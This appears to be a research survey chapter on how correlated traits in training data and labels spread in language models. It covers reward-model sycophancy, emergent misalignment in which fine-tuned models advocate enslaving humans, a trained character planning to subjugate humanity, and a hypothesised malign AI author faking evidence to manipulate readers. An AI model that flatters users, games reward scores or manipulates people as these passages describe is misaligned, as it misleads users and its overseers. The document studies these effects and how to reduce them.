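These figures give a rough estimate of how much more verbose answers become when a model is conditioned on high helpfulness. In the older collection, the top helpfulness score is 1.24 standard deviations above the average, and the correlation with verbosity is 0.26. If the relation is linear, an answer with that score should be 1.24 × 0.26, or about 0.32, standard deviations more verbose than average, which is 0.29 points on the scale from 0 to 4. The same calculation for HelpSteer2 gives only 0.04 points. Wang, Dong and colleagues think that length and complexity influenced the newer annotators less. The newer answers also came from stronger models and were three times as long on average.

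SteerLM also has a separate label for verbosity, and specifying it works like specifying the register along with an author. The older version set both verbosity and complexity to 4. The newer one sets both to 2 and keeps helpfulness, correctness and coherence at 4. Separating helpfulness from correctness this way would be much harder, because their correlation is 0.94 and helpful but incorrect answers are rare.

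Many developers instead use a reward model, which gives each answer a single score, to train other models. A reward model may learn that long answers are good simply because people preferred them more often. Lists, bold text and emojis can also raise scores. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) reports that correcting such biases made the resulting language models more truthful in three of four settings.

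Agreeing with the user can raise the score too. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) used prompts that contained a user's mistaken belief and compared 64 sampled answers that agreed with it to 64 that corrected it. Public reward models gave the agreeing answers a higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of the prompts. A model trained to maximize such a score will sometimes confirm a mistake because people tend to like agreement.

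### Politics in truth labels

Even a label for true statements may be correlated with political leaning. In *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models*, Fulay, Brannon and colleagues (2024) trained reward models of three sizes on four datasets of true and false statements about subjects such as science and everyday facts. The models then scored 13,855 pairs of political statements written by GPT-3.5. Each pair had one left-leaning and one right-leaning statement on the same topic and in a similar style. In 11 of the 12 combinations of dataset and model size, the left-leaning statements scored higher on average. The gap usually grew with model size.

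Fulay and colleagues looked for the cause in the training data. Explicitly political examples made up at most about 2% of any dataset, and removing them didn't remove the lean. The lean could also have come from wording, for instance if words like "not" were more common in both false and right-leaning statements. To test this, they trained a very simple model that used only short sequences of words. It showed a similar lean for one of the four datasets but no clear pattern for the other three, so most of the effect remains unexplained.

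Whether this is leakage depends on the statement. A truth label might properly favour one side on climate change, where claims can be true or false, but it should be neutral on whether taxes should be lower, which is mostly a matter of values. The models favoured the right on taxes and the death penalty, and the left on climate, energy and labour unions.

Recent chat models also lean left by default. *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* (2026) found this in all six models tested, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Their answers moved right when the person asking was described as a conservative Republican, and the models that leaned furthest left moved most. The audit attributes part of the lean to what the model infers about the person asking. It does not test whether truth labels contribute, so it isn't evidence for or against the result for reward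 models.

### Asking for exceptional research

In *Conditioning Predictive Models*, Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023) consider labels intended to elicit better work than people usually produce. They treat a language model as a predictor of which text would appear, given the prompt. Their example is research on alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what people intend. Given the title "A full solution to the AI alignment problem", GPT-3.5 generated an explanation that no single solution exists. When they changed the title to that of a technical report from ARC, a research group in the field, it generated text that claimed to present a full solution. The new label made the text more confident, but nothing suggests that the text contained a solution.

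A label for exceptional work also says something about the author. Hubinger and colleagues compare very strong chess games from 1990, when the players would have been human, with equally strong games from 2022, when at least one of them was almost certainly a computer. To see how the same inference works for research, suppose that AI systems write 10% of all texts, and that 20% of their texts but only 1% of human texts are exceptional. By Bayes' rule, the probability that an AI system wrote an exceptional text is

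0.1 × 0.2 / (0.1 × 0.2 + 0.9 × 0.01) = 0.020 / 0.029 ≈ 69%

Asking for even better work further raises the probability that the text is AI-written. If 5% of AI texts and 0.01% of human texts meet the higher standard, that probability reaches 98%.

Hubinger and colleagues worry that the AI author might be malign and that its "solution" might be meant to manipulate readers. This could happen even if the predictive model is not especially capable, as long as it assigns some probability to such systems existing and imitates how one would write. Setting the quality directly, instead of conditioning on it, would leave the share of AI authors at 10%.

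The natural remedy is to ask for exceptional research by a human, just as a user can ask for informal text by A. But a prompt can only show evidence of a human author, such as a byline, which an AI system could fake. One proposal is therefore to describe a world where powerful AI is unlikely, for example because a disaster has destroyed the factories that make computer chips. This can also backfire if the disaster is less likely than a fake. Suppose the model assigns a probability of one in 1,000 that a malign AI already exists and would fake whatever evidence the prompt contains. If the disaster has a probability of only one in 10,000, a fake is about ten times as likely as a real disaster.

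Hubinger and colleagues raise objections to their other proposals as well:

- Training only on text from before powerful AI existed would leave out much useful data.
- Removing AI-written text from the training data would require near-perfect detection, and an AI system could still persuade people to write what it wanted.
- Dividing the research into many short, plausible requests would make each request safer, but every extra sample is another chance of getting a malign author.
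- Describing a world in which developers build AI safely would require knowing which methods are safe.
- Accepting only proofs that a computer can check would exclude most of the research that people want.

The last proposal is to use conditioning only for work that people could plausibly have done. This gives up the superhuman results that made the method attractive.

The whole argument depends on the model being a predictor of this kind, and Hubinger and colleagues are unsure whether that describes models trained with human feedback. They also have little evidence that a model infers an AI author. GPT-3.5 wrote an article about AI, and when they added "This article was written by" at the end, the model completed it with "an AI writer". When they put the same words at the start, it gave the name Sophia. They note that later training may have made this model more likely to call itself an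 AI.

### Asking for a high reward

The last kind of label describes an outcome. Some systems learn to act by training on records of past behaviour, predicting the next action given the current situation and the total reward that followed. The user then asks for a high reward to get good behaviour.

Suppose the records contain two actions, taken equally often. The safe action always gives a reward of 1, while the gamble gives 5 with probability 0.1 and otherwise nothing. Every record with a reward of 5 contains the gamble, so a model conditioned on a reward of 5 will always gamble, even though the gamble's average reward is 0.5, half that of the safe action. A reward of 5 is correlated with good luck as well as with the gamble, but the model can reproduce only the gamble.

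*You Can't Count on Luck* (Paster, McIlraith and Ba, 2022) shows that more data does not help. In its example, a safe action always gives a reward of 1, but some gambles happen to give the same reward. A model conditioned on a reward of 1 therefore does not reliably get it, even though the safe action guarantees it. Of the records with that reward, two thirds contain the safe action and one third contain a gamble whose average reward is −2.5, so a model that imitates these records gets an average reward of −0.17.

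They also proved when a model that imitates the records can reliably reach a goal. Roughly, knowing that the goal was reached must not change the probability of what happens after each action:

p(next state | history) = p(next state | history, goal reached)

In the example with two actions, a gamble wins with probability 0.1, but among the records with a reward of 5 that probability is 1, so the condition fails. The condition always holds when actions have fixed results. Paster and colleagues point out that in most of the standard tests at the time, actions had fixed or nearly fixed results, which hid the problem.

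Their remedy, ESPER, relabels each record with the average reward of its group. A neural network sorts the records into groups, and training penalizes it if knowing the group helps to predict chance events. In the two-action example, gambles would get the label 0.5 whether they won or lost, and safe actions would get 1, so asking for the highest label selects the safe action. The table gives average results on three tasks where the best possible score is 1.

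| Task | Conditioned on actual reward | Conditioned on average reward (ESPER) |
|---|---|---|
| Gambling | −0.02 | 1.00 |
| Connect Four | 0.80 | 0.99 |
| 2048 (a number puzzle) | 0.57 | 0.81 |

Luck can affect text labels in the same way. A post may get many votes because it appeared at the right moment, and an answer may get a 4 for helpfulness because it reached a generous annotator. A model conditioned on these scores will copy features of posts and answers that were merely lucky. Averaging over several annotators makes this less likely, much as ESPER averages over several gambles. The original HelpSteer had one annotator per answer, while HelpSteer2 had at least three. Wang, Dong and colleagues also clarified their instructions and discarded about half of the ratings. Agreement on helpfulness rose from 0.47 to 0.79, where 1 is perfect agreement.

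## Character traits that change together

A fine-tuning set can serve as a label for a kind of writer as well as for a single author. If every reply in the set supplies insecure code without a warning, a model can fit the data either by learning a narrow habit about code or by writing as the kind of person who would do this, who probably has other faults too. Which of the two it learns may depend on the relative strength of the features, as in the contests between pairs of features. A persona prompt, such as an instruction to talk like the user's closest friend, picks out a kind of writer by description instead of by example.

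By Bayes' rule, a few examples could be enough to shift a model towards malicious writers. Suppose that 1% of the writers in its training data are malicious, and that a malicious writer is ten times as likely as anyone else to supply insecure code without comment. Each such example multiplies the odds that the writer is malicious by ten, so the probability rises from 1% to 9% after one example, 50% after two and 91% after three. Fine-tuning doesn't literally perform this calculation, but it favours changes that make the examples more probable, including a shift towards malicious writers.

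Trait entanglement is a coupling inside a model by which inducing one behavioural trait makes another more or less likely. For traits X and Y, its size is

E = P(Y | X induced) − P(Y | X not induced)

Researchers can measure a correlation in the training texts by counting how often writers with trait X also show trait Y. To measure a coupling in the model, they have to induce X and see whether Y changes. A positive E doesn't prove that the training data contained the correlation, because fine-tuning can also damage a model in ways unrelated to X.

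### From documents to a coupling

Hahm, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Couplings*, deliberately put a correlation into the training data. They had a language model write 1,000 documents about an invented character with two unrelated behaviours. One such character, Ducky, explains science like a playful rubber duck and discourages human friendships. Another, Quanquer, is interested in quantum mechanics and wants to conquer humanity. Training on these documents, mixed with ordinary web text, had almost no visible effect on either behaviour.

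Hahm and colleagues then fine-tuned the models on 1,000 questions and answers that showed only one of the two behaviours. Across two models and three characters, the other behaviour appeared in 23% to 93% of test replies. It did not appear when they left out either stage of training. A model trained on text about Quanquer began to announce plans to subjugate humanity after fine-tuning only on enthusiasm for quantum mechanics. After fine-tuning on enthusiasm for chemistry or AI instead, it did so in at most 10% of replies. Without fine-tuning, prompts that asked for the first behaviour still brought out the second in 45% to 56% of replies.

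Behaviours can also become linked even if they never occur in the same document. Hahm and colleagues added documents about a second character, who discourages friendships and recommends whisky. After being fine-tuned on the rubber-duck style alone, the model recommended whisky in 64% of replies. Counting how often ducks and whisky occur together would not have predicted this. An author's name might likewise become linked to Latin phrases through academic writing, even if that author never used one.

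This is direct evidence that traits correlated in training documents can become coupled in a model. The experiment doesn't show how strong the correlation has to be, because each character always has both behaviours. In ordinary text, the link between two traits is usually looser, and many other texts contradict it.

### Emergent misalignment

In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned a language model on insecure code, and it began to advocate enslaving humans and give malicious advice on subjects unrelated to code (described in Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026, *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*). When training on a narrow task leads to harmful behaviour in unrelated areas, it is called emergent misalignment.

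Later work by Betley and colleagues describes a wider pattern called weird generalization. According to *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026), narrow behaviour in the fine-tuning data again becomes broader behaviour in the model. The data can look harmless, and the unwanted behaviour may appear only after people have started using the model. Both sets of experiments show that traits change together in the model. The claim that insecure code and contempt for people go together in human writing is an inference from these results.

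Vetter and colleagues reproduced emergent misalignment in four open models. They fine-tuned each on 5,400 subtly harmful answers about medicine, law or computer security, then asked it eight open-ended questions 30 times each. A judge model marked between 17% and 35% of the replies as misaligned. When they fine-tuned the models on good answers from the same fields instead, the share never exceeded 0.42%, or one reply in 240, so the subject matter did not cause the misalignment.

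To find out what fine-tuning had changed inside the models, researchers used sparse autoencoders, which split a model's internal activations into thousands of features that are mostly inactive at any given moment. Features for sarcasm, manipulation and attempts to unlock an "evil" assistant had become more active, while those for refusal, empathy and the assistant's own identity had become less active. Strengthening a single feature in one well-behaved model made 62% of its replies misaligned, more than any of the fine-tuning had. About a fifth of the features the researchers had picked out as promising caused misalignment, but randomly chosen features almost never did.

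These results support the idea that harmful examples select a persona the model already had. To see where such personas might come from, Vetter and colleagues searched a million web documents for text that activated the harmful features. They used these documents as a substitute for the model's training data, which the developers have not disclosed. They found recurring stories about villains, domination and harmful agency. These findings show that such characters exist in web text, but not that bad medical advice is more common in texts about them than expected by chance.

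Fine-tuning on the villain documents did not reliably cause emergent misalignment, but fine-tuning on machine-written questions and answers based on the same content did. However, Zhang and colleagues got broad misalignment from human-written answers to chemistry questions on StackOverflow, so the question-and-answer form may matter more than whether a machine wrote the text.

### Other explanations for emergent misalignment

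The persona explanation does not easily account for the results with StackOverflow answers. Zhang and colleagues made one set from the most upvoted answers and another from the most downvoted. The downvoted answers caused more misalignment, as one would expect if they suggested a worse kind of writer. But the upvoted ones caused some too, even though answers from a helpful chemist don't obviously suggest a bad character.

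An alternative explanation is that fine-tuning on any unfamiliar material makes a model partly forget its earlier safety training. Fine-tuning on the good answers in Vetter and colleagues' experiment did almost no harm, so forgetting can't be the whole explanation. But those answers came from another AI assistant and may have been closer to what the models already wrote than a chemist's forum posts were. If fine-tuning simply undid the safety training, a model should give harmful replies to the same questions as it did before that training. Zhang and colleagues found only a weak correlation, averaging about 0.3.

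Another explanation is that the activations for bad advice lie close to those for toxic text, so strengthening one strengthens the other, whatever kind of person the text suggests. This may not be a competing explanation, since the activations could lie close together because bad advice and toxic text co-occurred in the training data.

Examples also differ greatly in how much misalignment they cause. In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026), training on one selected 5% of the harmful data produced a misalignment rate of up to 60%, compared with 20% for a different 5%. In terms of the calculation with malicious writers, some examples may multiply the odds by far more than ten, while others hardly change them.

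Changing the pretraining data is the most direct way to test whether it causes a coupling. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) does this with deliberately simple artificial data in two variants, the second of which stands for misaligned behaviour. The experiment varied how much of the second variant a model saw in pretraining, aligned the model to the first variant, and then reversed this alignment on a single task. For an easy task, the share of the second variant in pretraining had little effect on how far the reversal spread. For a hard task, the ratio of the spread to the change in the task itself rose from about 0.20 to 0.37 when pretraining had contained more of the second variant.

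In an experiment with real text, researchers trained four versions of a model with 6.9 billion parameters, varying the training text about AI systems. After the same further training, the version trained on extra documents about misbehaving AI chose the misaligned option in 60% of test scenarios, compared with 46% for the version trained on ordinary data and 35% for a version trained on text about well-behaved AI instead of the usual material. "AI assistant" works as a label here, and the versions associated it with different conduct. The extra documents described situations much like those in the test, so ordinary stories about AI could have a smaller effect.

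### Warmth and reliability

People who want to seem kind often soften hard truths. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) therefore expected warm wording and accommodating behaviour to occur together in human text. If so, training a model to be warmer should also make it less willing to contradict users. They tested this by fine-tuning five models on 1,617 conversations between people and ChatGPT, after GPT-4o had rewritten the replies to sound warmer while keeping the content.

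Error rates rose by 8.6 percentage points on medical questions, 8.4 on common misconceptions, 5.4 on conspiracy theories and 4.9 on trivia. The average increase was 7.4 points, and it reached 11.9 when the user also mentioned being sad. When the user stated a false belief, warm models made 11 points more errors than the originals. (In their abstract, Ibrahim and colleagues give increases of 10 to 30 points, which is well above the average for plain questions.)

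Ibrahim and colleagues checked several other explanations. Warm models wrote shorter replies, but adjusting for length reduced the effect only from 7.4 to 7.0 points. They also fine-tuned three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold style. The cold models' error rates ranged from 3 points above the originals' to 13 points below, so fine-tuning on these conversations doesn't always make a model less accurate. Telling a model to be warm, instead of fine-tuning it, had a smaller and less consistent effect.

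Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher did not measure whether warmth and inaccuracy are correlated in the text that the models first learned from. They suggest that the coupling could instead come from human raters who reward warmth over correctness. It could also come from GPT-4o's rewriting of the replies in the fine-tuning set. The instructions, printed in an earlier version of the paper (Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, 2025), told GPT-4o to preserve every fact but also to validate users' feelings and reassure them. The researchers compared 50 rewritten replies with the originals. If replies outside that sample had become more agreeable as well as warmer, the models learned both traits directly from the fine-tuning set.

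Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026), in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*, attribute the loss of accuracy to the fine-tuning conversations rather than to warmth. They fine-tuned three models on 15,870 conversations from the same source, once with the original replies and once with warm ones. Averaging their results for trivia, common misconceptions and medical questions over the three models shows that accuracy fell by 6.3 points with the original replies and 5.9 with the warm ones, so warmth did not add to the loss on these tests.

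This seems to contradict the cold-style result, but the two teams' experiments may not be comparable. Shi and colleagues used about ten times as many conversations. One of their models was Llama 3.1 8B, the smallest model in the original experiment and the only one whose score on a standard test of general knowledge fell there, by 8.6 points. Ibrahim and colleagues ran their cold comparison only on larger models. Perhaps almost any fine-tuning degrades small models, while larger ones get worse mainly when the replies are warm.

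Another result from Shi and colleagues suggests that warmth matters. They built a smaller training set that matched the tests, with replies that were either always warm or adapted in tone to the question. Training on the always-warm replies now hardly affected accuracy on common misconceptions, but it made models more likely to contradict their own beliefs under pressure, as the honesty scores below show.

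| Model | Before training | Always warm | Tone adapted to the question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 50% | 27% | 42% |
| Qwen3 8B | 31% | 22% | 51% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 68% | 55% | 62% |

The adapted set included firm replies to users who were seeking agreement, so training on it affected more than tone. Even so, a model that is warm with everyone appears to give in to users more easily.

Naming both traits in the prompt can weaken the coupling, much as naming the register helps with an author. *FIGS* (2026) tested a prompt that tells the model to show warmth in proportion to what the user has disclosed and to hold its position under pressure. Sycophantic replies fell from 27.4% to 8.2% for GPT-6 Astra and from 64.4% to 24.9% for Gemini 3.8 Flash, and the models still acknowledged users' feelings at least as reliably as before. A neutral, purely factual prompt reduced sycophancy by a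 further 5 to 18 points, but the models then failed to acknowledge feelings in 8% to 42% of cases.

### Installing and removing a coupling

A 2026 experiment coupled two traits without using any documents that describe them together. It used adapters, small sets of extra weights that change a model's behaviour. The experimenter froze the adapter and trained the model underneath it, the reverse of the usual procedure.

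The first adapter made a small model, Qwen2.5-3B, write in capital letters. The experimenter then collected about 1,000 ordinary prompts with two replies each. One was the model's normal reply, and the other was its reply when told that it loves owls. With the adapter attached, the model trained on the owl replies. With the adapter detached, it trained on the normal ones. If θ stands for the model's own weights and δ for the adapter's, training changed only θ, to reduce

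−log p(owl reply | θ + δ) − log p(normal reply | θ)

The experimenter then removed the adapter. The model behaved normally by itself, but other methods of making it write in capitals, which were not used in training, now also made it love owls. These included a newly trained adapter, examples in the prompt, a reply already started in capitals and a direct change to the model's activations. Telling the model to write in capitals did not have a strong effect. The experimenter suspects that a model following such an instruction stays in its usual assistant persona. Instructions did trigger the couplings that Hahm and colleagues created through documents, so what triggers a coupling may depend on how it formed.

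The method also worked with emergent misalignment as the trigger. Using a larger model, Qwen2.5-7B, the experimenter linked owls to an adapter trained on harmful financial advice. After new training on the same advice, the model chose owls 91.7% of the time. After training on two other harmful datasets, neither of which was used to create the link, it chose owls 64.2% and 74.2% of the time. The preference for owls had therefore become linked at least partly to a general misaligned persona.

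To remove a coupling, the experimenter trained a new adapter on bad medical advice and attached it to the same 7B model. The experimenter then trained the model on prompts unrelated to medicine to match the original model's next-token probabilities. Some batches had the adapter attached, which trained the model to cancel the adapter's effects outside medicine. Others had it detached, which preserved the model's normal behaviour. After five rounds, each with a new adapter, the experimenter fine-tuned the model on three kinds of bad advice to see how far the harm still spread.

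| Bad advice used in fine-tuning | Broad misalignment before | After | Misalignment within the subject before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 26% | 11% | 56% | 46% |
| Finance | 50.9% | 26% | 90.3% | 91.9% |
| Sports | 21.5% | 8.9% | 89.5% | 90.8% |

Broad misalignment fell by about half or more for all three kinds of advice, even though the five rounds had used only medical advice. The model still learned to give bad financial and sporting advice as readily as before, which suggests that the link between bad advice and broad misalignment had weakened, rather than that the model had simply become harder to train.

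One person tested this as a proof of concept on small models and did not know whether the procedure had harmed other good behaviour. Training for just as long without an adapter would show how much of the improvement came from the adapter. The results also don't show how the original coupling arose, since a method can cancel a coupling whatever caused it.

### Raters from different countries

Preference ratings could carry traits of the people who gave them. A small experiment tested this with ratings from people in the United States, the United Kingdom, Chile and Mexico, using only conversations without political or other controversial themes. For each country, the experimenters trained a copy of Qwen2.5-0.5B, a very small model, on about 600 pairs of replies. Training raised the probability of the rater's preferred reply relative to the other one.

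The comparison covered 150 texts from the US model and 140 from the UK model on 22 measures of style. The largest gaps were in the use of digits and in length. Three small differences were reliable: the US model used more colons and a more varied vocabulary, and the UK model used more question marks. With 22 measures and 95% intervals, about one measure should appear to differ by chance alone. If the measures were independent, three or more would do so about one time in ten.

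A classifier given all 22 measures identified the right model for 52.67% ± 9.57% of the texts. Always guessing "US" would have been right for 51.7%, so the classifier had learned almost nothing useful.

The experimenters also compared the models' answers to international survey questions with those of people in each country. All four models matched American and British opinion better than Chilean or Mexican opinion. No model had a reliable advantage for its own raters' country, which it should have had if it had absorbed national opinions. The Chilean and Mexican models did slightly worse on their own countries than on the others.

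This is weak evidence that raters' nationality affects formatting, and no evidence that it affects opinions. An effect on opinions is still possible, because 600 pairs may be too few to change opinions the model had already learned. The experiment also didn't establish that national opinions correlate with what raters prefer in neutral conversations, so there may have been little about those opinions for the models to learn.

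### Side effects of strengthening a trait

Researchers can also strengthen a trait without fine-tuning, by finding a direction in the model's activations that goes with the trait and adding more of it as the model writes. *PERSONA* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.60 between the directions for "nervous" and "careless", and found that strengthening nervousness raised carelessness by 18% as much as it raised nervousness. If 0.60 is the cosine of the angle between the directions, a step of length 1 towards "nervous" is also a step of 0.6 towards "careless". The effect on behaviour was much smaller, so overlap between directions is only a rough guide to side effects.

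Two traits can also interfere with each other when a model is steered to strengthen both. In *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026), this happened only when both traits were easy to steer. Traits that a model showed by default were more stable. A tendency firmly established by training may therefore survive a change of persona better than one added later.

Safety behaviour can change as well. *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering* (2026) reports that directions for traits such as sycophancy and hallucination may partly overlap with a model's tendency to refuse harmful requests. Steering mostly made the models safer, but in one sycophancy result it made Llama less safe. Suppressing hallucination in Llama also reduced the coherence of its answers to 40%, while coherence stayed above 89% in the other cases. Each result comes from a single run, so the size of these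 side effects is uncertain.

In *Modeling Pathology-Like Behavioral Patterns in Language Models Through Behavioral Fine-Tuning* (2026), models fine-tuned on choices typical of depression also began to write negatively about themselves, although the training had not covered feelings. The paper's explanation is that such language helps to predict a depressed person's actions. That is plausible, since people who write about depression often describe both, but it again infers that the two are correlated in the data because they change together in the model.

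## Removing the correlation from the training data

People assembling a training set can try to remove a correlation before a model learns it. In the two-author corpus, where 450 of author A's 500 texts are academic, they could give the 50 informal texts more weight, add more informal texts by A, or label each text with its register as well as its author.

### Weighting by rarity

Setting the author means striking the factor p(a|z) out of the joint probability of a register z, an author a and a text x. Dividing each text's weight in training by that factor has the same effect:

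p(z) · p(a|z) · p(x|a, z) · 1/p(a|z) = p(z) · p(x|a, z)

The factor p(a|z) is the propensity score, the probability that a text carries its label a, given its other features z. Ordinary training sums the penalty −log p(x|a) over all texts with equal weight. Reweighting multiplies each text's penalty by 1/p(a|z), its inverse propensity weight, before summing.

A wrote 90% of the academic texts and 10% of the informal ones. A's academic texts therefore get a weight of 1/0.9, or about 1.11, and A's informal texts get 1/0.1, or 10. Each group now has a total weight of 500, so a model that fits the weighted data writes academically half the time when given A's name.

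The cost is precision, because half of what the model learns about A now rests on 50 texts. Statisticians express this loss as an effective sample size, the number of equally weighted texts that would give an equally precise average:

n = (Σw)² / Σw²

For A, this is 1,000² / (450 × 1.11² + 50 × 10²), so the 500 texts carry about as much information as 180 equally weighted texts. The loss grows quickly with the correlation. If each author wrote 70% of their texts in their usual register, 500 texts would be equivalent to 420, but at 99% they would be equivalent to only 20. Discarding 400 of A's academic texts would also balance the registers, but would leave just 100 texts.

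A developer can compromise by capping the weights. With a cap of 5, A's texts are worth about 312, but the academic ones still carry two thirds of the weight. If A had written nothing informal, reweighting would not help.

### Headlines, reviews and advertisements

Chai and colleagues tested reweighting on the reverse problem, in which the context overrides the label, as when an article's content makes their headline model miss the requested length. They trained a classifier to estimate the propensity score, which is the probability of the label given the article. They then resampled the training set, selecting examples with probability proportional to their inverse propensity weights. An article with a long headline that resembles articles with short ones would therefore be selected more often.

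They also developed a method called FAST (feedback aware self-training), which adds the missing combinations in four steps:

1. Train a model on the original data with control codes.
2. For each article, have this model write a headline under every code except the one that matches the original.
3. Check the new headlines with a classifier or a rule, and discard those that don't match their code.
4. Add the rest to the original data and train again.

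Tests of both methods covered headlines, search advertisements and meta-reviews, in which a senior reviewer sums up the other reviews of a research paper. For meta-reviews, the model had to write the next sentence with a requested purpose, such as naming a weakness. The upper part of the table shows how well a classifier predicted the attribute from the context alone, and the lower part how often the model's output matched the code.

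| | Headlines | Meta-reviews | Advertisements |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Attribute guessed from context** | | | |
| Original data | 80% | 60% | 45% |
| Reweighted data | 52% | 18% | 11% |
| Data with FAST's additions | 59% | 15% | 24% |
| Random guessing | 50% | 11% | 11% |
| **Output matches the code** | | | |
| Original data | 78.0% | 76.5% | 68.1% |
| Reweighted data | 79.0% | 71.2% | 70.1% |
| Data with FAST's additions | 82.5% | 87.1% | 80.5% |

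Reweighting removed nearly all of the correlation from the headlines and advertisements but hardly improved control. The professional judges who rated the advertisements found no gain from it. With reweighting, control fell on the meta-reviews, but this could be chance, since that result varied widely between runs. FAST left more of the correlation in the headlines and advertisements and still improved control on all three tasks.

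One article was about an earthquake warning app that had sent no alert. Asked for a short headline, the ordinary model wrote "Did Los Angeles' ShakeAlertLA app fail to warn of earthquakes?", which is over the 55-character limit. The model trained with FAST wrote "Did Los Angeles' ShakeAlertLA app fail? Not quite".

The check in step 3 discarded between 25% and 40% of the new texts, and leaving it out lowered control by 7 to 12 percentage points. Without the check, control for headlines fell to 73%, below the original model's 78%. However, the check does not need to be very accurate. With much weaker classifiers, control was still 86.1% for meta-reviews and 76.6% for advertisements.

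### Why reweighting hardly helped

Chai and colleagues suspect that duplicates are partly to blame. Redrawing A's 500 texts with the weights above includes each informal text five times on average and omits about 57% of the academic texts. A model can memorize the repeated texts instead of learning from them. To test this, Chai and colleagues drew 10,000 headlines by propensity without repeating any, and compared them with 10,000 drawn evenly. Control rose from 71.9% to 74.2%, a larger gain than reweighting had given on the full dataset.

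Wrong labels are another problem, because a mislabelled example looks like a rare combination and so gets extra weight. If someone mislabels 10 of A's papers as informal, those papers are 2% of A's texts but get 8.5% of the weight. Mislabelling can't explain the result for headlines, because a program measures their length, but it might explain the results for meta-reviews and advertisements, which people or classifiers labelled. Chai and colleagues point out that large pretrained models already learn well from a few rare examples, which leaves less for reweighting to improve.

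The weight of a headline depends only on the article and the code, both of which the model sees. Reweighting therefore changes how much each pair of article and code counts in training, but not which headlines are right for that pair. With unlimited data and a large enough model, reweighting would make no difference.

The small gain for headlines is poor evidence that reweighting would fail for authors, because the two cases differ. If the model is given an author's name but not the register, the weights depend on a variable missing from its input, and they change the correct proportion of academic text from 90% to 50%.

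### Rewriting A's papers

Adding 400 informal texts by A and 400 academic texts by B would bring every combination in the corpus to 450 texts. Generating these texts would be a form of counterfactual data augmentation, which adds versions of existing examples with one attribute changed. A language model could rewrite A's papers informally, which would also add informal texts on A's academic subjects.

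FAST's check is harder to apply to rewritten papers. A program can count the characters in a headline, and a classifier can detect whether a rewritten paper is informal, but someone also has to check that the paper still sounds like A. The paraphrasing experiment by Wang, Aggazzotti and colleagues suggests that rewriting can easily destroy an author's style.

The rewriter also has its own habits, and it would write eight in nine of A's informal texts. Suppose it uses a stock phrase in 30% of its texts, while A uses the phrase in 2%. The phrase would then appear in about 27% of the texts from which the model learns how A writes informally. It would also become a new correlated attribute, because it would be more common in the formerly rare combinations than elsewhere. Rewriting every text would remove this correlation but spread the phrase throughout the corpus.

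The rewriter may even bring back the original correlation. If its only examples of A's writing are papers, its informal version may be academic prose with contractions, and a lenient classifier would accept it. The developer can check for this by withholding some of A's 50 real informal texts from the rewriter and testing whether the rewritten texts show the same writing habits.

Some combinations of attributes make no sense. Chai and colleagues mention asking for a sentence about the authors' rebuttal in a meta-review where that doesn't apply, which could make the model invent a rebuttal. Similarly, an informal version of a proof might leave out the conditions that make the proof correct.

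The additions must also cover the contexts in which people will use the model. In *Conditional misalignment* (2026), Dubiński, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on recipes, of which 20% were fish recipes with a poisonous ingredient and the rest were harmless recipes without fish. The model gave no harmful answers to general questions. But when a user mentioned being bored on a fishing trip, 8.7% of its answers were misaligned, compared with none when the user was bored on a road trip.

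The harmless recipes confined the bad behaviour to fish and the sea instead of removing it. Similarly, if A's forum posts about cycling are added to the training data, the model given A's name could write informally about cycling but still academically about enzymes. A test on general prompts might miss this.

### Labelling the register

A developer can also leave the number of texts of each kind unchanged and put two control codes in front of every text, one for the author and one for the register. Ordinary training links A's name to the academic register because the name helps to predict it. If a code already gives the register, the name adds nothing to that prediction, so training no longer favors linking the two. The model can then use the name only for whatever distinguishes A from B within each register.

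The code only works this way if someone also supplies it at generation. A system can infer the register from the request (a wedding speech, for example, is normally informal) or pick one at random. Hu and Li pick the confounder's value at random, weighted by how common each value is in the whole corpus, and then generate the text. For A, this makes 50% of the texts academic, as in the interventional distribution.

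Leaving the register code blank is risky because the model either was never trained on blanks or has learned from them to guess the register from the name, which brings back the 90%.

Errors in the register labels also bring back some of the correlation. Suppose the labels are right for 90% of texts in each register, regardless of author. Then half of A's texts labelled informal are really academic, compared with about 1% of B's. A model trained on these labels would still have a leakage of about 0.49 between the authors when a user asks for informal text. If 99% of the labels in each register are right, the leakage falls to about 0.08.

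Hu and Li say that labeling the confounder throughout a corpus is often too expensive, so they work with labels for only 1% to 5% of the examples. In the two-author corpus, a random 5% would include two or three of A's informal texts. A classifier could label the rest of the corpus, but its mistakes would have the effect just described.

Labels also don't supply missing combinations. Gaudi and colleagues' image generators usually failed on those even when given both labels.

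### Inoculation prompting

Inoculation prompting labels the unwanted correlated attribute during training with an ordinary instruction that asks for it. For A's papers, the instruction might be "You always write in an academic register." After training, the user leaves the instruction out, in the hope that the model will write like A without the academic register.

In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) tried this with two traits that always occurred together. They fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on answers to mathematics questions, all written in Spanish and in capital letters. Ordinary fine-tuning taught the model both traits. When each training example began with "You always speak in Spanish.", the model later answered general questions in English but still often used capitals. When the instruction asked for capitals instead, the model later answered in Spanish and almost never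 in capitals.

Reweighting could not have achieved this, because the training data contained no English text in capitals. Inoculation works here because the model has already learned what "Spanish" means, so the instruction accounts for the language of the answer but not the capitals. It may be less effective for an author's academic register, which is much harder to separate from the author's manner than language is from capitalization.

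Tan and colleagues say the method works because the instruction makes the training text less surprising. For a choice between two options, training pushes the model's log-odds towards the observed option in proportion to 1 − p, where p is the probability the model already gives that option. If an instruction raises the probability of Spanish from 1% to 99%, the push falls from 0.99 to 0.01. Training then puts little pressure on the model to change how it writes when the instruction is absent.

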